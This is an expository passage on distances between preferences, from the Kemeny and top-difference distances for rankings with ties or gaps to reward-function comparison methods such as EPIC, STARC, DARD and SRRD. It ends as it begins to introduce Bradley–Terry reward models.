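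With p = 0, total indifference is at distance 0 from both a over b over c and its reverse, even though those two rankings are 3 apart. Setting p = 1/2 gives half the Kemeny distance and is the only choice that satisfies betweenness. This value suits an agent who tosses a coin when indifferent, since she then chooses against the other agent's preference half the time. With p = 1, a tie against a strict preference counts as a full disagreement, as in Ha and Haddawy's definition.

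These rules all treat a tie as indifference, but many ties come from the questionnaire, for example when a survey offers only five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Suppose one person ranks ten candidates strictly, and another only marks the first person's top five as acceptable and the rest as unacceptable. The second person's answers contain 20 tied pairs, so the Kemeny distance is 20, the same as if the two people had ranked ten pairs in opposite orders, even though their answers don't conflict. If the second person would rank the candidates within each group when asked, it makes more sense to treat the ranking as unfinished than to count the ties as indifference.

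### Incomplete rankings

A missing comparison can mean that the agent neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good, as when someone can't compare a career in music with one in medicine. It can also mean that the agent has a preference the analyst doesn't know.

In the first case, the gap is part of the preference, and the distance should record it. Kenneth Bogart extended Kemeny's approach to partial orders, which may leave some pairs uncompared. *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2022) gives the formula. Each agent's entry for an ordered pair of options is 1 if the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second and 0 if not. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two agents' entries. A reversed pair again counts 2, and a pair that only one agent compares counts 1.

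Bogart's partial orders don't allow ties. Cook and colleagues allow both ties and uncompared pairs by writing 1 for a preferred option, 1/2 for each option in a tie and 0 otherwise, so an uncompared pair gets 0 in both directions. An uncompared pair is then one unit away from a tie and from a preference in either direction. They prove that this is the only distance that satisfies seven axioms, which again include betweenness and neutrality. One axiom directly states that "a over b" and a tie are equally far from no comparison. An analyst who thinks an uncompared pair is closer to a tie than to a strict preference would have to reject that axiom.

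Nishimura and Ok object that the results can be hard to interpret. An agent who can't compare any of four options is at distance 6 from someone who ranks them strictly, and so is an agent who has the same strict ranking with the second-best and worst options swapped. The first agent's preferences give no guidance about any choice, while the second agent agrees with the original ranking on the best option and on half of the pairs.

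In the second case, where the preference exists but is unknown, we can consider every complete ranking that fits what the agent has said. Suppose one person ranks a over b over c, and another has told us only that she prefers a to c. If she has no ties, her full ranking is abc, bac or acb. The Kemeny distance is 0 for the first and 2 for each of the others, so the bounds are 0 and 2 and the average is 1.33. Two of her pairs are unknown, but she can't disagree with the first person about both, because if she preferred b to a and c to b, she would also have to prefer c to a. The analyst therefore has to find the bounds for the whole ranking instead of adding up the bounds for each pair.

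As with partly known utilities, the average requires an assumption that the bounds don't. Here, it is that all the possible rankings are equally likely. Both the average and the bounds become hard to compute by listing every possible ranking. For example, someone who names only her top three of ten options in order leaves 7!, or 5,040, possible strict rankings. Ha and Haddawy again estimate the average from random samples. Dezert and colleagues avoid listing the rankings by using belief functions, which can assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing that weight among them.

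Comparing only the pairs that both agents have ranked is simpler, but it breaks the triangle inequality. If one agent prefers a to b, another prefers b to a, and a third has compared only c with d, then the third is at distance 0 from each of the first two, even though the distance between those two is positive.

### Rankings inferred from spending and work

The bounds let researchers compare people who have never stated a ranking. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, infers preferences from what people chose and what else they could have afforded. If someone buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more, the choice reveals that she prefers A to B. Chains of such choices reveal further preferences, and Surana assumes that everyone prefers a bundle with more of everything. A computer program then searches for two complete rankings, one for each person, that fit the observed choices and disagree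 about as few pairs as possible. A second search finds the largest possible disagreement.

Surana illustrates the method with four bundles and two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann's choices show that she prefers bundles 2 and 4 to bundle 3, and Ben's show that he ranks 4 over 3 over 2. They certainly disagree about bundles 2 and 3 and agree about 3 and 4. They could agree or disagree about each of the other four pairs, so the share of pairs they disagree on is between 1/6 and 5/6. In the example, their true rankings differ on 4 of the 6 pairs.

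The data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows more than 5,000 American households. Surana used the waves from 1999 to 2019, held every two years, and excluded couples because their household's choices could reflect two people's preferences. That left 213 single people who were working in every wave. In the model, each person divides the day's 16 waking hours between work and leisure and spends the earnings on a single combined good. An hour of leisure costs the person's hourly wage.

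Surana calculated the distances from each person's first eight observations. About two thirds of the people each made choices that a single ranking could fit exactly. Surana kept the 171 people whose inconsistencies would disappear if their budgets were adjusted by less than 1%. For each pair of people, Surana compared their rankings of all the bundles either had chosen, leaving out comparisons in which one bundle had more of both goods.

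| Share of pairs of bundles on which two people disagree | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.7% | 64.2% |
| Median | 0% | 64.4% |
| Highest | 65% | 100% |

For at least half of the pairs of people, a single ranking could explain all the choices both people made. For some pairs, any two rankings that fit their choices disagree about at least 65% of the bundle comparisons. We can therefore reject the assumption that everybody has the same preferences, but we can't tell much about how different two typical people are. Their rankings could agree completely or disagree about more than half of the comparisons, and half is the average disagreement between two strict rankings drawn at random.

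More observations or stronger assumptions about demand would reduce some of this uncertainty. But even if we knew everyone's true rankings, the distances could violate the triangle inequality, because each pair of people is compared on its own list of bundles.

Surana then sorted the 171 people into types, never putting two people together if their lower bound was above zero. This required at least 29 types. Surana looked for a grouping into 29 types that kept the upper bounds within each type small, and also formed 29 types by age for comparison.

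Surana estimated how much income people would have needed in 2011 to be as well off as in 2007, before the financial crisis. The intervals were 45% narrower on average with the preference-based types than with the age-based types, and the share of people whom Surana could not classify as better or worse off fell from 40% to 20%. Narrower intervals aren't necessarily more accurate, and these can't be checked directly because nobody can observe a person's true cost of staying equally well off. Surana could, however, compare predicted choices with actual ones from 2015 to 2019. The preference-based types again gave much narrower predictions, but these missed the actual choice more often than the age-based predictions did, usually by a small margin.

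## When disagreement about the best options should count for more

Under the Kemeny distance, a disagreement about first place counts as much as a disagreement about last place. Suppose one agent ranks five options a > b > c > d > e. A second agent's ranking swaps only a and b, and a third's swaps only d and e. Each differs from the first agent on one pair, so both are at Kemeny distance 2 from the first. But the second agent chooses differently from the first whenever a and b are both available, while the third does so only when d and e are the only options available.

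Nishimura and Ok find the same problem in the 2020 US presidential election, which they treat as a contest between four tickets. Two voters who disagree about Trump and Biden but agree about the two minor tickets cast opposing votes, while two Trump supporters who disagree only about the minor tickets vote the same way. The Kemeny distance is 2 for both pairs.

### Counting choices from menus

A menu is any set of two or more options. An option is best for an agent if she prefers nothing else on the menu to it, so a menu can have several best options. To calculate the top-difference distance, Nishimura and Ok count the options on each menu that are best for one agent but not for the other, and add up these counts.

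In the example with five options, a and b appear together on 8 menus, because each of the other three options can be present or absent. On each of these menus, the first agent's best option is a and the second's is b, which adds 2 to the distance, for a total of 16. Swapping d and e changes the best option on only one menu, so that distance is 2.

The top-difference distance also separates the two agents in Nishimura and Ok's earlier example, who are both at Kemeny distance 6 from the ranking a > b > c > d. The agent who ranks a > d > c > b chooses differently only from the four menus that have two or more options but not a. Each of these menus adds 2, so her distance is 8. The undecided agent can't compare any of the options, so every option on a menu is best for that agent, and a menu with k options adds k − 1. The six pairs add 1 each, the four menus of three add 2 each and the full menu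 adds 3, for a total of 17.

An agent who finds all four options equally good is also at distance 17, because the best options on each menu are the same as for the undecided agent. These two agents are at distance 0 from each other, so the top-difference distance is only a pseudometric when it covers incomplete preferences. It is a metric on complete rankings, with or without ties. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, suggest measuring how undecided an agent is by the distance to the nearest complete ranking. For an agent who can't compare any of the options, that ranking is total indifference, so the most undecided agent possible would score 0.

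Ties can also carry too much weight. When two agents with strict rankings choose differently from a menu, that menu adds 2 to the distance, whatever its size. When one agent has a strict ranking and the other is indifferent among all the options, a menu of six adds 5. With six options in total, a strict ranking is therefore 129 away from total indifference but only 114 away from the opposite ranking. The top-difference distance fails the opposites test once ties are allowed, as the Kemeny distance does. An indifferent agent who picks at random will sometimes choose the same option as the agent with the strict ranking, whereas an agent with the opposite ranking never will. For agents with many ties, the chance that their choices differ is a better measure than the number of options that are best for only one of them.

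### Four conditions

Like Kemeny, Nishimura and Ok derive their distance from conditions, and they prove that no other distance satisfies all four:

- Additivity: if one preference lies between two others, its distances to them add up to the distance between them.
- Equal treatment: suppose an agent ranks two options below everything else and can't compare them. If she comes to prefer one of them to the other, her preference moves by a distance of 1, whichever two options they are.
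- Menu counting: adding or removing the judgment that a is better than b moves a preference in proportion to the number of menus on which that judgment decides whether b is among the best.
- Strict preferences only: two agents with the same strict preferences are at distance 0.

The additivity condition resembles Kemeny's betweenness, but it counts fewer preferences as lying between two others. Kemeny's definition places the ranking b > a > c between a > b > c and c > b > a. Yet agents with these three rankings each choose a different option from the full menu. The top-difference distances from b > a > c to the other two rankings are 4 and 6, for a total of 10, while the direct distance between those two is only 8. Nishimura and Ok place a preference between two others only if an agent can reach it by adding or dropping single judgments in an order that never moves her choices away from the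 target.

Without equal treatment, the other three conditions allow each option to have its own weight. A political analyst could then count disagreements about the two major tickets more heavily than disagreements about the minor ones. The proof is a weaker argument for this distance than Kemeny's proof is for his, because the menu-counting condition already assumes most of the conclusion. Someone who doubts that every menu matters equally has no reason to accept that condition.

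### Calculating the distance and turning it into a share

With 20 options there are more than a million menus, but strict rankings have a shortcut. Two agents choose the same option x from a menu exactly when everything else on it is below x in both rankings. If k(x) options are below x in both rankings, there are 2^k(x) sets from which both choose x, including the set that contains only x. There are 2^m − 1 non-empty sets of m options, and each set from which the agents choose differently adds 2, so

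distance = 2 × [2^m − 1 − (2^k(x) added up over all options x)].

For the rankings a > b > c > d > e and b > a > c > d > e, k is 3 for a and b, 2 for c, 1 for d and 0 for e. The sum is 8 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 23, so the distance is 2 × (31 − 23) = 16, as before.

A raw distance is hard to interpret without knowing the largest possible distance. It also depends on the number of options, since adding one that both agents rank last doubles the raw distance.

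| Options | Menus | Largest distance between strict rankings | Largest distance with ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 22 | 26 |
| 5 | 26 | 52 | 70 |
| 6 | 57 | 114 | 178 |

For strict rankings, dividing the distance by its largest possible value gives the share of menus from which the agents choose differently. With five options, swapping the top pair changes the choice for 16/52, or 31%, of menus, and swapping the bottom pair changes it for 4% of menus. If the study also includes rankings with ties, the analyst should divide all distances by 70. The same swaps then give 23% and 3%, which are no longer shares of menus.

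When ties are allowed, the distance is largest between two agents who rank two groups of options in opposite ways. The groups are as equal in size as possible. One agent ties the first group for first place and ranks the options in the second group below it, with no ties among them, and the other agent does the reverse. If the groups have g and h options, the distance is m × 2^(m − 1) + 2 − 2^g − 2^h.

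### Why the distances don't fit on a map

Nishimura and Ok prove that the top-difference distance between incomplete preferences over three or more options cannot be represented as straight-line distance between points, however many dimensions are used. An analyst therefore cannot rely on plotting agents as points to show the exact distances between their preferences.

Three options are enough to show that these distances can't always be represented as straight-line distances between points. One agent can't compare any of the options, and a second judges only that a and c are both better than b. The distance between these two agents is 3. A third agent judges only that a is better than b, and a fourth judges only that c is better than b. Each of them is at distance 2 from the first agent and 1 from the second. Since 2 + 1 = 3, both would have to lie on the straight line between the first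 two agents, two thirds of the way from the first to the second. They would then be at the same point, but the distance between them is 2.

Nishimura and Ok say that the Kemeny distance avoids this problem when there are no ties. But Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024) prove in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* that the problem arises even for strict rankings, for a broad class of distances that includes Kendall tau and top-difference.

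This rules out applying methods that assume Euclidean geometry, such as least squares or k-means clustering, directly to the raw distances. Methods that need only a table of distances still work, including hierarchical clustering and finding the agent with the smallest total distance to the others.

The square root of the top-difference distance is a Euclidean distance. To see this, suppose each agent has a list with one entry for every option on every menu, which is 1 if the option is best on that menu and 0 if not. The top-difference distance between two agents is the number of entries in which their lists differ, which is also the squared Euclidean distance between the lists. An analyst can therefore use Euclidean methods on the square roots, but taking roots shrinks the ratios between distances. In the example with five options, swapping the top two options creates 8 times as much distance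 as swapping the bottom two, but only 2.8 times as much after taking roots. Also, the average of several lists usually doesn't correspond to any preference.

### Giving each position its own cost

A more direct remedy is to give more weight to swaps near the top. Can (2014), in *Weighted distances between preferences*, studies distances that depend on where in the rankings a disagreement occurs. Among these, he identifies a "path minimizing function" as the only metric that generalizes Kemeny's. Each pair of neighboring places has a weight, and the distance is the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one ranking into the other.

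Suppose that swapping the first two of three options has weight 1 and swapping the last two has weight 0.5. The distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of swaps that turns one into the other. Reversing a > b > c takes three swaps. Starting with the top pair gives 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and starting with the bottom pair gives 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, so the distance is 2. The triangle inequality holds because a series of swaps from R to S, followed by one from S to T, leads from R to T.

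For strict rankings, the top-difference distance is a special case. With m options, swapping the options in places k and k + 1 gives a distance of 2^(m − k), so each swap counts half as much as the one above it. With five options, the distances are 16, 8, 4 and 2. The decline is so steep that, with ten options, swapping the top two gives a distance of 512, while completely reversing the other eight gives only 494, even though it reverses 28 pairs instead of one.

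Kumar and Vassilvitskii also assign a weight to each swap of neighboring places, because errors near the top of a page of search results matter most. For each option that moves, they average the weights over the places it moves, rather than finding the series of swaps with the smallest total weight. An option that stays where it is gets an average of 1. Each reversed pair then adds the product of its two options' averages to the distance. Suppose the weight is 1 for swapping first and second place and 0.5 for swapping second and third. Turning a > b > c into b > c > a gives averages of 0.75 for a, 1 for b and 0.5 for c. The reversed pairs are (a, b) and (a, c), so the distance is 0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125.

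This distance can violate the triangle inequality, although Kumar and Vassilvitskii claim that it never does. With the same costs, the distance from a > b > c to c > b > a is 2.06, but the steps through a > c > b and c > a > b are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which total 1.5. They treat the averages as fixed weights on the options, but the averages change with each pair of rankings. The cheapest-route distance is therefore safer for clustering or any other method that relies on the triangle inequality.

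Their separate proposal for handling similar options does satisfy the inequality. It weights each reversed pair by how different the two options are, so swapping two nearly identical search results has little effect even at the top of the page.

Weighting positions also requires a strict ranking, because tied options have no definite positions. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) criticizes Kumar and Vassilvitskii for breaking ties arbitrarily, which can make the result depend on an order the agent never expressed. The top-difference distance doesn't need to break ties.

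### Choosing by the decisions the agent will face

Weights for positions or menus can't be derived from the rankings, so choosing them takes a further judgment. The top-difference distance also involves such a judgment, because counting every menu once amounts to assuming that all menus are equally likely and equally important. Menus would be equally likely if each option were available half the time, independently of the others.

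Aveni and colleagues study a broader family of distances that can weight menus differently by size. If only pairs count, the result for strict rankings is proportional to the Kendall tau distance. If all sizes count equally, it is the top-difference distance. Another choice of weights corresponds to a model in which each option is independently unavailable with some fixed probability.

Suppose an assistant orders lunch from the open restaurant it ranks highest, and each of five restaurants is open independently with probability p. If the assistant swaps the user's top two restaurants in its ranking, it orders from the wrong one whenever both are open, which has probability p². If it swaps the bottom two, it orders from the wrong one only when both are open and the other three are closed, which has probability p²(1 − p)³.

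| Chance that each restaurant is open | Wrong order, top pair swapped | Wrong order, bottom pair swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 0.08% |

At 50%, the top swap counts 8 times as much as the bottom swap, the same ratio as in the top-difference distance. At 90%, it counts 1,000 times as much. At 10%, the two count nearly equally, which is close to the Kemeny distance, where they count exactly the same.

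Giving weight to choices from larger menus can also change which ranking best represents a group. Suppose three people rank a > b > c, three rank c > b > a, and one ranks b > a > c. Majorities of four to three prefer b to a and b to c. Yet a > b > c has a total top-difference distance of 28 from the seven people, less than any ranking with b at the top, because only one person would choose b from the full menu. Aveni and colleagues prove that an option with majority support against every rival is guaranteed to come first in the closest ranking only if menus of three or more have no weight.

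An analyst should therefore start by listing the decisions the agent will face. If it will mostly choose between two options at a time, with every pair equally common, the Kendall tau or Kemeny distance is suitable. If it will choose once from the full list, only the first choices matter, though a distance based on them alone will be 0 for different rankings that share a first choice. If the menus vary and the analyst has records of how often each one comes up, they can weight each menu by its frequency and calculate how often the two preferences would lead to different choices. This also works when options disappear together, as when a storm cancels all flights from one airport.

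Some decisions depend on the bottom of the ranking. A committee that will drop the worst of ten proposals should give the most weight to swaps in the last places. Position weights allow this, but non-negative menu weights don't, because they never count a lower swap more than a higher one. When nobody knows which decisions will arise, the analyst can repeat the calculation with several values of p and check whether the same agent stays nearest.

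## Comparing reward functions for tasks with many steps

An agent that chooses once from a menu needs only a ranking of the options. Many AI systems act in a series of steps, and each step affects what they can do next. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to every possible step, where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy's return is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and the agent prefers policies with higher returns.

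Two reward functions express the same preference when they rank all policies in the same order. Positive affine transformations preserve this order in a task that never ends, but so do other changes. A distance that is invariant only to positive affine transformations can therefore be large between two reward functions that express the same preference.

### Potential shaping

Suppose a cleaning robot starts in the hall and at each step either stays where it is or walks between the hall and the kitchen. Its user assigns a reward of 1 for a step spent in the hall, 3 for a step in the kitchen and 0 for a step spent walking. The discount factor is 0.5.

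Potential shaping assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The table uses a potential of 2 for the hall and 6 for the kitchen.

| Step | User's reward | Shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 6 = −5 | −5 |
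| Stay in the kitchen | 3 | 0.5 × 6 − 6 = −3 | 0 |

Shaping has changed every reward. No positive affine transformation could produce the new rewards, because the rewards for staying in the two rooms differ before shaping and are equal afterwards. The Pearson distance between the two lists of rewards is 0.57.

The ranking of policies is the same, though. With the user's rewards, walking to the kitchen and staying there has a return of 3, staying in the hall has a return of 2, and walking back and forth has a return of 0. With the shaped rewards, the returns are 1, 0 and −2. Each return is lower by 2, which is the potential of the hall.

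This happens because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Over T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, and the second is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where every state has potential c/(γ − 1).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their result also shows that shaping is the only additive change guaranteed to preserve those policies when nothing is known about the task.

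Shaping can change which action is better when a task ends. If the robot's task ended after one step, staying in the hall would earn more than walking under the user's rewards (1 against 0) but less under the shaped ones (0 against 1). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting the potential of every final state to zero. The shaping term is then −2 whether the robot stays or walks, so staying is again better. A time limit can leave a small error. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), episodes stop after 324 steps and γ is 0.99, so the error is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

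Two reward functions at distance zero can also differ in how easily an agent learns from them. Engineers use shaping because it can reward an agent for partial progress long before it reaches a goal.

### Redistribution and the policy-order theorem

For an agent that can compare all lotteries, positive affine transformations are the only changes to the utility function that preserve its preferences. The robot has fewer options to compare. We can describe each of its policies by how often it takes each kind of step, with later steps discounted. Staying in the hall gives a count of 2 for that step and 0 for the others. Walking to the kitchen and staying there gives a count of 1 for the walk and 1 for staying in the kitchen. To get a policy's return, we multiply each count by the reward for that step and add the results.

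The counts always add up to 2, so they resemble a lottery over steps. But the robot can't spend time in the kitchen without first walking there, so many lotteries over steps don't correspond to any policy. Two reward functions can rank those lotteries differently and still rank all policies the same way, which can happen when shaping turns one reward function into the other.

Another harmless change is redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the kitchen door jams half the time. One reward function gives 4 for getting through and 0 for failing, while another gives 2 in both cases. Trying the door has an expected reward of 2 under both functions. Redistribution can also change the reward for an impossible step by any amount.

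*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other.

Counting dimensions shows why no other changes are harmless. With S states and A actions, a reward function consists of S²A rewards. The step counts of all policies fill a region with S(A − 1) dimensions, and only the part of the reward function that varies across this region affects the ranking. The other S²A − S(A − 1) dimensions don't matter. Redistribution can change SA(S − 1) of them, and shaping can change the remaining S.

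The theorem depends on the environment. If someone repairs the kitchen door, trying it will always earn 4 under one reward function and 2 under the other, and the two may no longer rank policies the same way. An analyst who doesn't know where the agent will act therefore can't assume that redistribution is harmless.

### Standard form, norm, distance: EPIC

As with utility functions, an analyst can standardize reward functions before comparing them. This takes three steps:

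1. Map each reward function to a standard form that is the same for all versions the analyst regards as equivalent, apart from scale.
2. Divide the standard form by a norm, which is a measure of its length.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

Gleave and colleagues developed the first such method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in 2020. Its standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

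Here E is an average, A is a random action, and S and S′ are states drawn independently. If shaping raises the reward for steps into s′, it lowers the average reward for steps out of s′. The formula adds the two, so the potential of s′ cancels. The potential of s cancels in the same way, and the last term removes constants.

For the robot, we can let the reward depend only on the rooms before and after a step, and draw each of those rooms at random, with the hall and kitchen equally likely. The user's reward averages 0.5 for steps from the hall, 1.5 for steps from the kitchen and 1 overall, so the standard form for staying in the hall is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The shaped reward has averages of 0.5, −2.5 and −1, so its standard form for the same step is also 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

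The Pearson distance between two standard forms then covers the other two steps. EPIC doesn't use the environment's rules of movement, so one number can describe two reward functions across many environments. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret, which here is the return an agent loses under its own reward function R₁ by following the best policy for another, R₂:

regret ≤ 16K‖R₁‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ).

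‖R₁‖₂ is the overall size of the rewards. K measures how poorly the steps used in the comparison cover those the two best policies take. The limit shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. For the robot, K is 8 if all steps count equally, so even at an EPIC distance of 0.01 the limit is above 4, while the user's best and worst policies differ by only 3.

### STARC and regret

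The distances in *STARC* use the environment's rules of movement, so their standard form can remove redistribution as well as shaping. One such form, Value-Adjusted Levelling, is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

V(s) is the return from state s under a policy the analyst fixes in advance, and S′ is now the state that actually follows s and a. Averaging over S′ removes the effect of redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the potentials cancel.

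If the fixed policy is to stay put, V is 2 in the hall and 6 in the kitchen. These are the potentials in the table, so the column of shaped rewards is the standard form of both versions. Each shaped reward is how much better or worse that step is than staying put. Walking to the kitchen gains the user 1, and walking back loses 5.

With n for the norm and m for the final measurement, the distance is

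d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂))).

The next table compares the user's reward function with others, using Euclidean length for n and half the Euclidean distance for m. Losses are shares of 3, the difference between the user's best and worst returns. The last column gives the most the user can lose when the robot switches to a policy that the other reward function ranks at least as high as the current one.

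| Other reward function | Distance, V from staying put | Distance, V from random moves | Loss from its best policy | Largest loss from a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 for staying in either room | 0.47 | 0.32 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 for staying in the hall, 1 for the kitchen | 0.83 | 0.60 | 33% | 89% |
| User's rewards times −1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The reward functions in the second and third rows have the same best policy, staying in the hall, but the distances and the last column depend on all policies. For example, a robot that likes both rooms equally would switch from staying in the kitchen to an even mixture of staying in the hall and walking back and forth. The robot's return is 1 either way, but the user's return falls from 3 to 1.

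*STARC* uses this last kind of loss, measured as a share of the range of returns, to define two properties. A distance is sound if the largest loss is at most some constant U times the distance, so a small distance guarantees a small loss. It is complete if the largest loss is at least some positive constant L times the distance, so a large distance guarantees that some switch causes a large loss.

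Every STARC distance has both properties, and we can see why from the step counts. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in the region of possible counts. As with lotteries, two agents disagree about a change of policy only if the change falls in the wedge between their lines of indifference. If the angle between their directions is small, the user is nearly indifferent to every change in the wedge. If the angle is large, the region contains two policies whose difference lies well inside the wedge, so the user can lose a lot.

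Any two distances that are both sound and complete also agree up to constant factors. In the table, the two versions differ by a factor of at most 1.5. When two reward functions are almost equally far from a third, the choice of standard form can still change which one is nearer. The constants U and L also depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't correspond to the same loss in every environment.

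EPIC isn't complete in this sense because it keeps differences that come only from redistribution, so two reward functions that rank all policies alike can be a positive distance apart. It also isn't sound, because rewards for impossible steps can hide real disagreement. Suppose two reward functions are exact opposites for every step the robot can take, but both give a million for the impossible step of choosing to stay in the hall and ending up in the kitchen. That reward dominates both standard forms, so the EPIC distance is close to 0. The limit that Gleave and colleagues proved still holds because the million also makes ‖R₁‖₂ very large.

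Some of this is unavoidable because EPIC doesn't depend on the environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that if an environment moves the agent to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return and regret is always zero. So no distance that ignores the environment can guarantee a minimum regret above zero in every environment.

*STARC* also tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. With Euclidean length used throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for Value-Adjusted Levelling. Replacing Euclidean length with norms based on the largest entry reduced the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.052.

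### When the data lack the necessary steps

EPIC's standard form uses rewards for steps between every pair of states. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected that many of these steps are impossible, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. The data used to learn a reward function contain no such steps, so the rewards it assigns to them are arbitrary.

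Their method, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the shape of EPIC's formula but draws S′ from the states that can follow s, and a further state S″ from those that can follow s′:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a task in which an agent crosses a space full of bouncing balls. They trained a neural network to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward function. An agent trained on the network's rewards did at least as well as one trained on the true rewards, with average scores of 12.0 and 9.6. Yet with data from random actions, the EPIC distance between the network and the true reward function was 0.690, while the DARD distance was 0.028. The EPIC distance was even larger than the Pearson distance computed without first putting the reward functions in a standard form, which was 0.642.

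In a second task, with a simulated robot arm, EPIC also ranked two learned reward functions in the wrong order. It placed the one learned from comparisons closer to the true reward function (0.165) than the one learned from numerical rewards (0.182), although agents trained on them scored 32.8 and 82.3, respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050.

DARD's last term can still include impossible steps, because S″ is a state that follows s′ and may not be able to follow S′. *STARC* gives an example with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does. All policies are equally good, but two reward functions that differ only on impossible steps have a positive DARD distance. Wulfe and colleagues themselves found that DARD is sensitive to noise when all nearby steps have almost the same reward.

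Possible steps can also be missing from the data. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) consider a 10 by 10 grid with at least 10,000 combinations of start cell, action and end cell. An agent that moves only to neighboring cells can make fewer than 400 of them. When EPIC estimates its averages from a sample, it adds up the rewards it has and divides by the number that full data would contain, so each missing reward counts as 0.

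To measure the error, Nyanhongo and colleagues gave every step between eight states a reward of 1, then added random shaping in each of 1,000 trials. The standard form should be 0 every time, and with complete data it was. When steps were missing, some of the shaping remained. The results had a standard deviation of 2.84 with about 33% of the steps missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing, both larger than the original reward of 1.

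Their own standard form, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), has eight terms:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ those that follow s. S₃ contains all starting states in the data, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first three averages leave terms containing the potentials of S₁ to S₄, and the other four cancel these terms. Most of these averages use steps that the agent can take.

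Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the error from leftover shaping is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward. SRRD's limit is half of DARD's only because their error measure divides the leftover shaping by the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD. Both limits allow the same leftover shaping, 8M/3.

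The experiments are better evidence. On grids of 20 by 20 cells, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward function with samples from a shaped version of it, so the distance should have been 0. When the agent could move only to neighboring cells, the samples covered less than 10% of all combinations. EPIC then did little better than comparing the rewards without a standard form, and SRRD came much closer to 0 than EPIC or DARD.

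They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, in seven settings with four kinds of reward function each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. With game scores from StarCraft II as rewards, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. However, identifying an agent is a different task from predicting regret. SRRD also removes only shaping, not redistribution.

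Nyanhongo and colleagues reject Value-Adjusted Levelling because calculating V can take as much work as training a policy. *STARC* replies that an analyst can estimate V by sampling from the environment, but such estimates can be poor. In the robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward function and its own shaped version was 0.90 when it should have been 0. For comparison, the estimated distance to the opposite reward function was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the five reward functions tested in the expected order.

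### Reward models trained on pairs of answers

Developers of language models often train a reward model by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces by giving each answer a positive strength p. A judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If r is the logarithm of the strength, then for answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x,

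P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

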